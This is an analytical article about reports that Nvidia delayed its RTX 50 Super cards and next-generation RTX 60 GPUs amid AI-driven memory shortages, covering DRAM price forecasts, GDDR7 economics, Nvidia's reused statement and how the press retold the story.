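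GamesRadar+'s *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60-series graphics cards could be sidelined until 2028* calls a wait until 2028 the longest between generations in 20 years. It would also be the longest ever, since Nvidia generally replaced its cards about once a year before 2016. Any launch after May 2027 would break the record, so even kopite7kimi's January forecast implied a record wait. But in December 2026 the RTX 50 generation is 23 months old, younger than any of the previous four generations were when Nvidia replaced them. So far, gamers have missed the RTX 50 Super update, and the RTX 60 delay is still a forecast.

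Buyers of cheaper cards could wait longer, because Nvidia usually releases its fastest cards first. TechRadar's *'There's a good chance RTX 6060 comes out in 2029'* reports the October forecast, which PlayGround.ru's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 6060 может задержаться до 2029 года* attributes to a post by Kepler_L2 on the gaming forum NeoGAF. The 44-month gap in PlayGround.ru's headline runs from the RTX 5060's launch in May 2025 to January 2029. The RTX 5060 came out 23 months after the RTX 4060.

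## Why memory went to AI chips first

The "one reason" Nvidia's managers reportedly gave for delaying the RTX 50 Super combines two problems: memory had become expensive, and the AI business needed it first. Nvidia and its board partners can charge gamers more to cover expensive memory, at the risk of losing some buyers, but they can't build gaming cards with memory that has been used in other products.

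### How AI data centres took up the supply

An AI server needs HBM for its GPUs and ordinary DRAM, often a type called DDR5, for its main processors. Memory makers produce both on wafers. DRAMeXchange's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026), a note from TrendForce's memory research service, explains that HBM needs significantly more wafers than ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits. A maker that processes more wafers may therefore produce little extra memory. In May TrendForce (2026) reported that HBM was reducing the capacity left for ordinary DRAM.

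AI companies also began to buy much more ordinary DRAM. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, run code, search databases and open web pages. Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck told journalists in March 2026 that this work runs on ordinary processors, according to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026). Those processors need their own DRAM. According to Counterpoint Research figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers*, HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but HBM's share of all DRAM revenue fell because sales of ordinary DRAM grew faster.

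Memory makers have favoured their most profitable products. In October 2025 DRAMeXchange expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM3e, a current generation of HBM, from early 2026, and thought suppliers might shift capacity towards server memory. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* later relayed TrendForce's finding that server memory modules had become more profitable than HBM. If a customer refuses a maker's HBM price, the maker can now produce server memory instead. Gaming memory has to compete with both for capacity. Even Samsung's own phone business has suffered. TechRadar reports that the company made a record operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 while its phone and network division made a loss.

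More factories would increase supply, but they take years to build, and memory makers were at first cautious about expanding. In *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025), TrendForce expected DRAM investment to rise by only about 14%, from $53.7 billion to $61.3 billion, and to focus on better processes and HBM rather than capacity. Several makers have since started to expand. DRAMeXchange expects construction and equipment installation to delay their new lines until the second half of 2027, with no substantial output before 2028.

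### Prices and the outlook

Large buyers usually agree on contract prices for memory each quarter. Evertiq (2026) and EMSNow's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* give TrendForce's figures for ordinary DRAM for the winter of the decision. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives them for late 2026, and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives them for 2027.

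| Quarter | Price change from the quarter before | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | Reported |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | Forecast |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | Estimate |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | Forecast |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | Forecast |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | Forecast |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | Forecast |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | Forecast |

Price increases in the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 would together nearly triple the price of memory. Nvidia's managers made their decision during this period. They could not have known the full size of the next increase, but Nvidia buys so much memory that it would have had some warning from its suppliers.

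DRAMeXchange estimates that the shortfall behind these prices is only 1% to 2% of demand in 2026. But a cloud company that lacks the last few per cent of its memory may have far more expensive equipment standing idle, so it will pay almost any price for the missing memory. According to TechRadar, the contract price of a 2GB DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue across the whole market was 369% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while shipments rose by only about 4%.

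Gamers are bidding for memory against the big cloud companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that these companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that the share going to memory and flash storage will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 of capital spending in 2025, they would spend $93 on memory and storage in 2026 and $202 in 2027, while their spending on everything else would fall from $105 to $95. That seems hard to sustain for long, and DRAMeXchange names the cloud companies' budgets as the main uncertainty, since some of them already spend more cash than they bring in.

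For now, forecasters expect prices to rise more slowly, and hardly any expect them to fall. On TrendForce's figures, DRAM would cost 8% to 31% more at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, a Korean news article of 25 November, that some Chinese cloud companies had cut their DRAM orders for 2027 and that North American ones quickly took the freed supply.

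Han (2026) gives a much gloomier forecast in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*. Industry sources told the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. This probably refers to the memory left over for buyers without long-term contracts. It can hardly refer to total production, since makers are trying to get more out of their existing lines. The buyers affected could well include small board partners that have to find their own GDDR7.

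### Where gaming cards compete with AI for GDDR7

Nvidia's largest AI chips can't use the GDDR7 meant for an RTX 5080 Super, but Nvidia can put it into other products for AI and professional work.

In July TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super GPUs have reached board partners* named two such products that use the same 3GB modules as the Super cards, the RTX Pro 6000 and Rubin CPX. TweakTown is right about the RTX Pro 6000, which has 96GB, but Rubin CPX was no longer a competitor. Nvidia had announced this AI accelerator in September 2025 to speed up the processing of long prompts, before a model produces the first word of its answer. PC Gamer gives its memory as 128GB of GDDR7, as much as eight RTX 5080s have. (128 isn't a multiple of three, so the design can't have used 3GB modules alone.)

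Buck told journalists in March 2026 that "we've pulled CPX". Nvidia wanted to focus on another chip, which speeds up the rest of the answer, and would consider CPX again for the next generation. PC Gamer also cites a report by the Korean publication The Elec, whose sources saw no orders for the circuit boards and memory that CPX would need and considered it "effectively cancelled". ServeTheHome notes that Nvidia has never officially said that CPX is cancelled. CPX may still have influenced the decision in December, when Nvidia presumably still planned to sell it and needed to reserve memory, but it can't explain why the Super cards were still on hold in July.

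TrendForce's comments on graphics memory changed over the year, and they don't fit neatly with the idea that AI products were grabbing all the GDDR7:

- For the first quarter of 2026, StorageNewsletter carried its view that demand for graphics memory had softened after downward revisions to Nvidia's RTX products.
- For the third quarter, DRAMeXchange wrote that the RTX Pro 6000 had not brought the expected wave of GDDR7 orders, and that weak laptop sales had reduced demand further.
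- For the fourth quarter, 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reported that AI chips were now the main source of GDDR7 demand, while output stayed limited because makers were giving their advanced production lines to server DRAM.

TrendForce described demand for GDDR7 as soft in the first quarter. If Nvidia had wanted the memory then and failed to get it, TrendForce should have seen unmet demand. Its comment fits better with Nvidia scaling back its own plans, either because of the price or because suppliers had warned it not to expect more. By the autumn the pressure came from both supply and demand, but TrendForce still blamed the low output on server memory, which no graphics card uses.

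The prices explain why a maker would stop producing GDDR7. A 2GB GDDR7 module cost a rumoured $20 in July, less than half the price of an ordinary DDR5 chip of the same capacity in September. The prices are two months apart, and the two chips may not cost the same to make, but the gap is large. In September, TweakTown's *Micron reportedly ends production of 2GB GDDR7 used in GeForce RTX 50* (2026) reported that Micron had stopped making both of its 2GB GDDR7 chips, only months after increasing production.

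In the same comparison, the 3GB module's rumoured price works out to $24 per gigabyte, almost as much as DDR5. The 2GB module is the outlier, with a lower price per gigabyte. If the two modules' prices converge, it may be mostly because the 2GB module becomes more expensive.

### What a gigabyte earns in each card

Thirty-two 3GB modules are enough for one RTX Pro 6000 or four 24GB RTX 5080 Supers. The table compares what buyers pay per gigabyte of memory. It uses launch prices for the existing gaming cards, including TechSpot's figure of $550 for the RTX 5070, and $8,000 for the RTX Pro 6000, roughly what shops asked in 2025. The 5080 Super has no official price, so the table lists it twice, once at the price of today's 5080 and once at $400 more to account for the more expensive memory.

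| Card | VRAM | Price | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 12GB | $550 | $46 |
| RTX 5080 | 16GB | $999 | $62 |
| RTX 5090 | 32GB | $1,999 | $62 |
| RTX 5080 Super, same price as the 5080 | 24GB | $999 | $42 |
| RTX 5080 Super, with dearer memory | 24GB | $1,399 | $58 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 96GB | $8,000 | $83 |

The four Super cards would bring in $4,000 to $5,600, and the single professional card $8,000. To match that, an RTX 5080 Super would have to cost $2,000, as much as an RTX 5090 did at launch. The professional card also needs only one GPU, though a large one, while the gaming cards need four. At $999, the Super would bring in less per gigabyte than the plain 5080 it replaced, so giving gamers more memory for the same price would be a poor use of scarce modules.

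These are retail prices, and board partners and retailers keep part of them, so Nvidia's revenue per gigabyte is lower. The calculation also assumes there is demand for more RTX Pro 6000 cards. If DRAMeXchange was right that orders were weak in the third quarter, Nvidia could have filled them all and still bought modules for gaming cards. In that case, the obstacle was the price of the modules rather than competition from the professional card.

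### Gaming's shrinking place in Nvidia's accounts

According to TrendForce, The Information's article reported that gaming made up about 8% of Nvidia's revenue in the nine months to October 2025, down from about 35% in the same months of 2022. It also reported operating margins of about 65% for compute and networking, the segment that includes AI chips, and about 40% for graphics. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of making the products and running the business.

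Gaming revenue rose from roughly $7 billion in those months of 2022 to $12 billion in 2025, but its share of total revenue fell sharply because AI revenue grew much faster. The 40% margin is for the whole graphics segment, which also includes much more expensive professional workstation cards, so the margin on gaming cards alone may well be lower.

The imbalance has grown since. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Blackwood puts the rest of the company's revenue at about $8.2 billion, or 7%. Nvidia's total revenue rose by $19.6 billion in that quarter, more than twice the revenue from everything outside data centres.

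The 7% is an upper limit for gaming because it also includes products such as professional cards and chips for cars. The Information could calculate its 8% because Nvidia then published gaming revenue separately, whereas the newer headline figures divide the company into data centres and a remainder that includes gaming. That remainder has grown by around 40% in a year, from about $5.8 billion, without a new gaming card. Gamers paying higher prices could account for the growth, as could workstation cards or the RTX Spark laptops. Investors therefore can't work out from these figures what the RTX 50 Super delay cost Nvidia.

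Gaming's small share of Nvidia's revenue matters when gaming and AI chips compete for something scarce, such as wafers, memory or a supplier's goodwill. Nvidia will then almost certainly favor AI chips, because their margins are higher. Without that competition, the small share wouldn't explain why Nvidia would hold back a finished product, since more gaming sales would still add revenue.

### AMD, TSMC and the price of a Super card

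HotHardware suggested weak competition from AMD at the high end as an explanation for the delay. That would let Nvidia delay the cards without losing many sales, but Nvidia would still need a reason to want a delay. Nvidia also didn't release the Super cards when AMD gained market share during 2026. The best evidence against this explanation is that the 9GB RTX 5050, a budget card, is reportedly also on hold, even though AMD does compete in that part of the market. Its three 3GB modules would cost $180 to $210, and the existing 8GB card launched at $249.

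Limited capacity at TSMC is a good explanation for smaller supplies of every gaming card and for a late RTX 60, but it doesn't explain the Super's delay well. The Super cards would reportedly reuse existing GPUs, so switching to them would need no extra wafers. The silicon is also a minor cost. TechSpot estimates that a wafer on TSMC's 4-nanometre process cost about $18,000 in 2022. The GB203 measures 378 square millimetres, so about 150 fit on a wafer, at roughly $120 each before defects and packaging. The memory for an RTX 5080 Super would cost four times as much. Nvidia could have used the wafer for AI chips worth far more than $18,000, but the same is true of the wafers it uses for the ordinary 5080.

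The remaining explanation is that a Super card would be too expensive to sell. Tom's Hardware concluded in July that the 3GB modules would push shop prices well beyond Nvidia's target. This is also part of the managers' reason, since AI demand made the modules expensive. Price explains the later history better than a diversion of GDDR7 does, because it doesn't require another product to have been using up the modules, and it applies to the cheap 5050 as well as the 5080 Super. It works less well for December 2025, when much of the rise in memory prices was still to come. Perhaps Nvidia delayed the cards then to keep its options open, and the price kept them on hold afterwards.

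Most of the support for this comes from module prices given by one anonymous source, and better evidence would have to come from inside the supply chain. Nvidia's purchase records would show whether it bought 3GB modules and put them into professional cards or never ordered them. Price quotes to board partners from December 2025 would show whether the Super was already unaffordable then. The return of the RTX 3060 isn't evidence either way, because that card uses neither GDDR7 memory nor a chip made by TSMC.

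Outsiders will have to infer the reason for the delay from what Nvidia does when conditions change. If the Super cards appear within a few months of the modules becoming cheap, price was probably what held them back. If Nvidia still holds the cards back until AMD launches a faster one, HotHardware's guess will look much more plausible. But TrendForce forecasts no fall in DRAM prices in any quarter of 2027, and by the time prices do fall, Nvidia may be preparing the RTX 60 and have no use for an RTX 50 update.

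## How Nvidia and the press responded

Nvidia responded to the report with a short statement that it had first used three weeks earlier, about a different story. The statement did not settle several of these questions, which Nvidia could have answered briefly.

### Nvidia's statement

Tom's Hardware printed Nvidia's statement in full. It begins, "Demand for GeForce RTX GPUs is strong, and memory supply is constrained." Nvidia adds that it continues "to ship all GeForce SKUs" and is "working closely with our suppliers to maximize memory availability". An SKU, or stock keeping unit, is a version of a product that is sold separately, so the 8GB and 16GB RTX 5060 Ti are two SKUs.

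TechRadar reports that The Information got the same reassurance. At least three other outlets received the identical text. Straw (2026) added it to *Nvidia Won't Release A New Graphics Card This Year*, an article for the games site Insider Gaming. Kotaku quotes it from IGN, and tbreak's *Nvidia RTX 6000 delay pushed to 2028 over memory shortage* from PCMag.

Nvidia's remark about strong demand is the least surprising part of its response, since most companies would say the same about their own products. But it contradicts HotHardware's suggestion in December that Nvidia was cutting production because it expected fewer buyers.

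Nvidia acknowledged that "memory supply is constrained," which agrees with the main reason Ma and Liu gave for the delay. But it didn't specify the kind of memory or explain what it had done about the shortage. "Constrained" could mean that suppliers had no more GDDR7 to sell, or that they had some at a price Nvidia didn't want to pay.

Nvidia's statement that it still ships every model applies only to cards already on sale, so it would be true even if Nvidia had delayed the RTX 50 Super and cut production of the current cards. Nvidia also referred to maximising memory but didn't say which products the memory was for, so it could get every module its suppliers can make and still put AI first.

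Nvidia's statement did not address the Super cards, the production cuts or the RTX 60. The FPS Review's *No New RTX Gaming GPUs in 2026* (2026) calls it "notably non-committal", and Kotaku stressed that Nvidia wasn't denying anything. Nvidia's silence on the Super cards and the RTX 60 is weak evidence that they were delayed, because companies seldom discuss unannounced products and Nvidia could hardly have denied a delay without admitting that the cards existed. But it could have said that it was making as many RTX 50 cards as before without revealing any secret. That it didn't counts slightly in favour of the production cut, though the press office may just have reused an approved statement.

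### The same words in January

The text dates from 15 January 2026, after a remark by Asus had led to reports that Nvidia was discontinuing the RTX 5070 Ti. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Denies EOL Rumors for GeForce RTX 50 Series* (2026) quotes the question that Hardwareluxx, a German hardware site, had asked Nvidia: "What changes are occurring in the GeForce ecosystem given the current memory market?" Nvidia did not name any changes in its reply.

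*'Demand for GeForce RTX GPUs is strong'* (Tom's Guide, 2026) at first used a machine translation of that reply. Nvidia then sent the site the English version, which matches the February statement word for word.

This explains why the statement fits Ma and Liu's article so badly. In January, Nvidia used the words "ship all GeForce SKUs" to answer claims that it had dropped a current card. Ma and Liu don't make that claim in the known passages of their article. TechRadar noticed that Nvidia had reused the statement. Kotaku called it a "new statement", but it was new only in that IGN had just received it.

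AMD was more forthcoming in January. David McAfee, the vice-president in charge of its Ryzen processors, told Gizmodo that AMD's long relationships with memory makers gave its graphics business the supply and prices it needed. But according to The FPS Review, McAfee also said that without memory at the right price, building cards that hit the right price was "tough math to put together". In July, an anonymous source described the same problem for the RTX 50 Super.

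### What Nvidia has said since

Nvidia gave investors more information than it had given gamers. Kotaku (2026) quotes its late-February earnings call, in which managers said they expected gaming supply to be "very tight" for "a couple of quarters". Colette Kress predicted that supply constraints would be "a headwind to gaming in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and beyond", meaning from February 2026. It is unclear who said that there could be growth if things improved by the end of the year, because Kotaku credits the remark to Jensen Huang in one paragraph and to Kress in another.

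These remarks go further than the statement because they cover gaming specifically and include a rough duration, but they concern supply and revenue, not any new card. Kotaku also reports that sales of gaming GPUs fell 13% in the latest quarter and attributes the drop to buyers balking at the prices. It offers no evidence for that explanation, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of demand as "strong".

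The next remark that gamers noticed came in November, while Huang was briefly out of his job. Jacob Freeman, Nvidia's GeForce Evangelist, gave a one-word answer when the question came up of whether GeForce was finished. Killian (2026), in *Is This The End Of GeForce?*, sums up the answer as meaning the party isn't over yet. Freeman was defending the brand, and a brand can continue for years without a new card. Nvidia has still not publicly discussed the RTX 50 Super or given a date for the next generation.

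### From a paywall to Reddit

The story spread quickly, although few people could read the original article. By the end of 5 February, Ganti (2026) had covered it for Notebookcheck in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 Super refresh and RTX 60 series reportedly delayed* and credited The Information "via Reddit", so somebody had posted the text there within hours.

More than twenty outlets eventually retold the story. None of them cited a new source for the December decision, and the main thing they added by their own reporting was Nvidia's statement. Some worked from other retellings:

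- Zuhair (2026), in *NVIDIA Reportedly Won't Launch the RTX 50 SUPER Series This Year*, summarised the report for Wccftech. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumors* (2026) names Wccftech as its source. Both put the words "no plans" in quotation marks as The Information's, although the article's free opening and the passages that circulated don't contain them.
- KitGuru's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 debut might be delayed* credits The Information "via Tom's Hardware". It also has Nvidia moving its "entire supply" of fast memory to AI products, which would have left none for the cards it was still shipping.
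- techyes' *Nvidia rtx 50 super 60 series delay* (2026) carries the same text as Bonifield's article for The Verge.

The FPS Review said that "multiple secondary sources" had corroborated The Information's report. Those sources were repeating the report and had no independent knowledge of the delay, so they did not corroborate it. The FPS Review's own article contains two sentences that are nearly identical to ones in Tom's Hardware.

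Other news that week made the story easy to believe. According to Sherwood News' *Nvidia reportedly won't release a new gaming graphics chip this year*, Valve had delayed its Steam Machine console the night before because of memory and storage shortages. A day earlier, Nintendo's president had warned that memory prices could hurt profits.

### How the wording changed

The retellings differ most in how final they make the delay sound. Barrientos's (2026) article for Gadget Review is titled *NVIDIA Will Not Be Releasing A Single GPU in 2026*, while DIGITIMES Asia's is titled *Nvidia delays new gaming GPU as AI boom strains memory supply*. Ma and Liu themselves wrote that Nvidia was "delaying Kicker" and "slashing" production of current cards, and would "push back" the next generation.

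| Subject | Retold by | Wording | Compared with Ma and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 50 Super | Bonifield | "delayed" | Same meaning |
| RTX 50 Super | HotHardware | "pushing back" | Same meaning |
| RTX 50 Super | heise | "scrapped" for 2026, "apparently been canceled" | Stronger |
| RTX 50 Super | TweakTown | "canceled" the 2026 launch | Stronger |
| RTX 50 Super | Barrientos | "won't manufacture them" | Stronger |
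| RTX 50 Super | tbreak | Cancelled "entirely" | Stronger |
| RTX 50 Super | DIGITIMES Asia | "next-generation" GPUs postponed this year | Wrong product |
| Current cards | TweakTown | "halting RTX 50 production" | A cut has become a stop |
| Current cards | Barrientos | Production cut "by 20%" | Figure from another rumour |
| RTX 60 | Bonifield | "might miss 2027" | More cautious |
| RTX 60 | Tom's Hardware | "confirmed" to be delayed beyond 2027 | More certain |
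| Past releases | Sherwood News | "For the first time in its history" | Was "first year in three decades" |

"Delayed" and "pushed back" are interchangeable. "Canceled" is defensible as long as the year stays attached, because a launch that won't happen in 2026 is cancelled as a 2026 launch. Readers tend to forget the year, though, and heise drops it in the line under its own headline. (The English version of heise's article is a machine-assisted translation, so "scrapped" may not be quite what the writer meant, and the article does leave open a release in 2027.)

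tbreak and Barrientos changed the meaning. Someone deciding whether to buy an RTX 5080 in February might wait for a delayed card with more memory, but not for one that Nvidia would never make. Ganti handled the same doubt better by reporting that Nvidia had pushed the cards back and then arguing that it would be "reasonable to assume" they were dead, because Nvidia might not be able to keep the price of the extra memory in check. Readers can tell which part is the report and which is Ganti's opinion.

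The worst of the changes is "halting" in TweakTown's summary, because a halt would have meant no new RTX 50 cards once stocks ran out. The article below it correctly uses "slashing".

Tom's Hardware probably used "confirmed" to mean "also reported", as journalists often do, since it notes a few lines later that Nvidia "has not commented directly on these delays". But the claim about the RTX 60 delay was the least suited to that word, because Ma and Liu gave no source for it. The FPS Review then repeated the claim. Sherwood News' version of the history is wrong, since Nvidia released no graphics chip in 1996.

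Straw similarly exaggerated when it wrote that Nvidia had said it would revive older cards. In January, Tom's Guide had described this only as an idea that Huang "didn't dismiss out of hand". The claim proved correct when the RTX 3060 came back in June.

### What commentators made of it

Few writers were surprised. PC Gamer called the news "about what we thought" and said that The Information's source on production cuts made earlier reports of a cut of up to 40% more credible. But the source gave no figure, so their account supported only the claim that Nvidia was cutting production, and Peddie's shipment counts later ruled out a 40% cut.

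TechRadar also thought the article made an earlier rumour of a year without new gaming GPUs more credible. That rumour came from MEGAsizeGPU, who by June was saying the cards were back on track for 2026. The Information's report depended little on that source.

PC Gamer also gave a reason why Nvidia couldn't fall back on a cheaper update, a Super card with higher clock speeds but no extra memory. The RTX 50 cards overclock well, meaning that owners can safely run them faster than the factory setting, so such a card would have offered buyers little that they couldn't get for free.

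Kotaku argued that Nvidia was doing "exactly what every market signal" was telling it to do. PC gaming had brought in $4.3 billion in the latest reported quarter, three and a half times Nvidia's record quarterly revenue in 2014, but only 8% of the company's revenue for the latest quarter. Kotaku added that the $20 billion Nvidia was about to invest in OpenAI was more than gaming would earn in a year, which is correct if gaming revenue continues at the same rate ($17.2 billion a year). Engadget drew a harsher conclusion from similar figures, writing that Nvidia was "essentially brushing off" gamers.

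Nvidia's gaming revenue had grown by 30% over the same period, according to the copy of The Verge's article on techyes. Companies don't usually abandon a business that brings in $17 billion a year and is still growing, so gaming's small share of revenue doesn't show that Nvidia has lost interest in it.

Others thought waiting made business sense whatever happened to memory. Tom's Hardware reader thestryker commented that Nvidia had no real competition and might as well "save the super launch until there's a reason for it". heise quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, telling analysts that "our focus is on enterprise" and on the premium end of the market, which does not sound like a threat to Nvidia's gaming cards. Zuhair agreed that a break from gaming was the more attractive option for Nvidia, but pointed out that it would leave board partners with few options. Companies that depend mainly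 on graphics cards have much less other business to rely on during a delay than Nvidia, which can sell AI chips.

Another Tom's Hardware reader, DS426, predicted Super cards in 2027 and the RTX 60 in 2028. Benchlife and kopite7kimi gave the same years in June and September, so their forecasts may not have required much inside information.

The press gave gamers conflicting advice. PC Gamer suggested that anyone with a reasonably powerful card might want to keep it. Tom's Guide told people building a PC to "stop waiting for the next big thing" and buy what they could find. Tom's Guide had the better advice for anyone who needed a card anyway, since prices kept rising through the first half of the year.

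In November, TechRadar's *'They don't want to sell you powerful cards, it's that simple'* reported growing anger at Nvidia after a rumour that the 24GB RTX 5080 had been cancelled. The complaint in the headline makes sense only if Nvidia could sell such a card at a price people would accept, which is doubtful given the rumoured cost of 3GB modules.

### The share price

Investors hardly reacted. In *Nvidia Stock Wobbles As AI 'Memory Crunch' Kills 2026 Gaming GPU Launch*, published at 12:39 on the day of the report, Lahiri (2026) wrote that the shares were trading slightly lower. However, the price line at the end of the article has them up 0.51%, at $175.08. They may have recovered between the writing and the publishing. Traders also had other Nvidia news to consider that day, including a stalled review of its chip exports to China and its planned investment in OpenAI.

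Straw puts Nvidia's market value at $4.259 trillion. A 0.51% change in that value is about $22 billion, more than Nvidia's gaming business was earning in a year.
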